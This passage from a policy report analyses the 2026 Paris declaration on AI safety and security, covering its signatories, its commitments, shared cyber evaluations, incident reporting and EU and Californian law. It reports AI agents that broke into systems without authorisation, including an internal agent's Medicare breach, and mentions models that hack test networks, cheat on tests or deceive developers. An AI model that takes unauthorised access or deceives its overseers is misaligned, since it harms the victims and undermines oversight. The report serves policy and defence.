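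The ministers considered creating the group but did not decide to do so. They did not say who would belong to it or who could call a meeting, and their statement mentions no agreed definition of an incident or deadline for reporting one. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had hoped for more. In September he said he was working with G7 counterparts to set up an AI safety organisation, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027, so the group's future depends heavily on a government that has warned against letting dialogue drift toward global governance.

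### Who signed in Paris

President Macron's office published the Paris text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), while the Dutch government calls it the Paris Declaration. It is separate from the 2025 Paris summit statement and the older Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace.

Macron hosted the meeting of about 50 participants on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, as did all six smaller companies Macron had invited to the G7 lunch in June: Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Mistral, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society groups also signed: Yoshua Bengio's LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect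 and the French foreign policy institute Ifri.

| Signatories | September Call for Control, first list | Paris, 9 November | Paris, 10 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 20 | 6 | 9 |
| G7 countries among them | Canada, Germany | Canada, France | Canada, France, Japan, UK |
| Companies | None | 10 | 9 |
| Civil society groups | None | 4 | None listed |

France was the only one of the first six governments that had not signed the September appeal, an absence that Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted at the time. The 10 November list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) includes Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, so the report that Prime Minister Takaichi had not signed was out of date within a day. Sakana AI is missing from the list, and it is unclear whether the company withdrew or officials left it out by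 mistake.

The text also seems to have changed at a late stage. In the French and Dutch versions, the signatories want quick results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian version lacks "verification", which means checking whether others keep their promises. No version explains how those checks would work.

Fifteen of the countries that signed in September, including Australia and Germany, were not on the Paris list by 10 November, and neither was the European Commission. Their absence may not mean they object to the text, since Macron's meeting was much smaller than the General Assembly.

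The absence of the United States and China from the list of signatories matters more. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting but his government did not sign. Google and Meta did not sign either, although both had sent people to the G7 lunch, and no Chinese developer signed. The declaration therefore covers OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents account for most of the known accidental break-ins, but not the makers of the strongest models that criminals can download. A Chinese signature was possible, since Zhipu had signed the Seoul safety commitments in 2024.

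### The three commitments

The signatories want to protect "citizens, businesses and institutions". They name no attacker and do not mention energy or power grids. Some of their promises are much firmer than others.

| Commitment | Firm promises | Weaker wording |
|---|---|---|
| Common evaluation | Establish a common framework; publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format; create a public repository | What the repository "could" contain |
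| Responsibility by role | Developers disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks, and build in ways to shut models down | Independent testing "where appropriate"; clearer legal responsibility for large-scale damage |
| Incident reporting | Governments offer whistleblowers confidential channels | Common classification of incidents; timely sharing; a possible cooperation mechanism |

The common framework is meant to cover dangerous misuse, including cyber attacks, as well as risks from models' growing autonomy. This is more specific than the September appeal, which asked for common standards without mentioning hackers.

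Under the second commitment, all signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. That promise requires little in a country whose authorities have set no such standards. Developers also promise to support independent testing in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". OpenAI and Anthropic already let outside institutes test some models, so they could probably keep this promise without changing what they do.

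The shutdown promise is more useful because it explicitly covers training and internal use. OpenAI's Medicare agent was internal, so a promise limited to public products would not have covered it. Still, a developer can shut down an agent only after noticing what it is doing, and OpenAI took weeks to notice the Medicare breach.

Developers also acknowledged the risk of "abliteration" (altering a model's weights so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests) but did not promise to address it. An attacker using Kimi K3 would not need abliteration, since the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting AISI's hacking tasks.

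### How a shared cyber evaluation could work

The signatories have not described a procedure, but they could start from the British and American institutes' joint test of Kimi K3 in July. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so any institute can download it and run the same tests. A closed model is harder to share. Its developer would normally keep the weights on its own servers and give evaluators an account there with the safeguards switched off.

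Each account adds a security risk, so it would be safer to let one or two institutes test each closed model while the others help design the tests and check the records. For American models, the obvious choices are CAISI and AISI. But the declaration would not prevent the White House from asking companies to delay AISI's access again, as it did in September.

The institutes would then have to agree on tasks and test conditions. The tasks should include writing exploits for known flaws and taking over simulated office networks. At least one network should contain operational technology, because a power company needs to know whether a model can get from the office network to the systems that control its turbines. The conditions would include how many tokens a model may use and whether a security team is watching. AISI's own token limits differ forty-fold between two kinds of test, so two institutes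 that set their own limits could easily publish very different scores for the same model. The institutes should also have someone check the test records for cheating.

Institutes that test under agreed conditions could combine their results. If a model takes over a network in 3 of 10 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 65% (the 95% confidence interval). If five institutes each make 10 attempts and the model succeeds in 15 of the 50, the range narrows to about 18% to 45%. The 50 attempts would be affordable, at about $21,000 in total, based on the median computing cost of $429 per run for GPT-6 Astra's attacks on AISI's hardest network.

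### What to publish and what to hold back

Evaluators can safely publish success rates, test conditions and general lessons for defenders, such as which kinds of weakness the models exploited most. They should withhold working exploits, details of unpatched flaws, prompts that get past a model's safeguards and, at first, complete records of successful attacks.

Publishing the tasks themselves carries two less obvious risks. A developer could train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and get a high score that is weak evidence of the model's skill on new problems. Worse, someone could use a large collection of automatically scored hacking exercises to train a model to hack by trial and error. The signatories suggest including "benchmarking tools" and red-teaming protocols, which are procedures for attacking a system to find its weaknesses, in the public repository. They will have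 to interpret "non-sensitive" narrowly when deciding which of these to publish.

A criminal could also use a public ranking of open-weight models to choose which one to download. This is a weaker reason for secrecy, because the criminal can try several models for a few dollars each. Defenders gain more from such a ranking, since it shows them what almost anyone can now do.

Too much secrecy would make the evaluations hard to trust. If a developer and a friendly government announce that a model has passed, a hospital in Sierra Leone cannot judge what that means. The institutes could share full results with one another and publish a summary, then release more once makers have patched the flaws and evaluators have stopped using the tasks.

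### Who reports a break-in, to whom and how fast

The third commitment covers "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and warning signs of serious harm. Companies would share information about these with governments and each other, and governments would warn other governments. The information should be "timely", but the signatories did not set a specific deadline or name an office to receive it.

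In a workable system, a developer that discovers a break-in by an AI agent would alert the victim and the victim's national cybersecurity agency within a day, and tell its own government at the same time. The first report could be short, covering only which system the agent entered, when, what it could reach and whether it is still running. An explanation of the cause can wait, because investigators may need weeks and an early answer is likely to be a guess.

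Reports between AI companies could also be valuable. Other developers started searching their old records only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. If OpenAI had shared its earlier warning signs with them, they might have started sooner.

The threshold for reporting is hard to set. OpenAI found the Medicare breach among "billions" of training and evaluation runs. If one run in a million looked suspicious enough to report, every billion runs would produce a thousand reports, and officials would soon stop reading them carefully. Unauthorised access to someone else's computer is a better trigger than suspicion because it is fairly clear and does not require proof of harm. Developers could report less serious warning signs in a monthly summary.

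### What the law already requires

Companies and infrastructure operators in Europe already face much more precise duties than those in the declaration.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU NIS2 directive | Operators of essential services, such as power companies | National cyber authorities | 24 hours after learning of a significant incident |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products | National response teams and ENISA | 24 hours after learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw |
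| Code of practice under the EU AI Act | Developers that have signed its safety chapter | The European Commission's AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| California's frontier AI law | Frontier developers | The state's emergency services office | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Paris declaration | Companies and governments | Not specified | None |

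The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations poses such a risk. Developers of these models must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find and protect the models from theft. They must also report serious incidents "without undue delay". Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that breaks these rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

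These rules apply to foreign companies that offer such models in the EU, and releasing the weights does not exempt a model with systemic risk. Google and Meta therefore have legal duties there even though they did not sign in Paris. Google has signed the EU's voluntary code. Meta refused to sign it but must still comply with the Act.

OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August. The EU's five-day deadline would have made it report the breach by 17 August, 24 days before it wrote to Australia, but the report would have gone to Brussels rather than Canberra. The deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware of an incident, so it would not have helped OpenAI notice the breach sooner. It is also unclear whether the duty would have applied, because the Act is mainly about models that companies put on the European market and this agent was internal.

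California's law has a different gap. Loss of control is a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured, though the law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. An agent that quietly reads files on a government server would probably not be covered.

The declaration could fill some of these gaps, since it covers internal use and its signatories say that governments should share reports with each other. But nobody can fine a company for ignoring it. Stanciuc reported that the French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks force, and the absence of shared risk limits supports that view. Even a developer that wanted to comply could not tell from the text how dangerous a model must be to justify delaying its release.

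Public promises can still have some legal effect. American consumer protection law forbids companies from deceiving their customers, so a developer that promised a shutdown mechanism and never built one might face legal action. A promise to support testing "where appropriate" would be much harder to enforce.

The declaration adds most in countries that have no binding rules of their own for frontier developers. Britain and Japan have relied mainly on voluntary cooperation, and their governments could now ask the companies that signed for a firm reporting deadline. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported after the meeting that Britain also plans to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. Australia was not listed as a signatory, but its planned legislation could give it stronger powers over developers than many signatory countries have.
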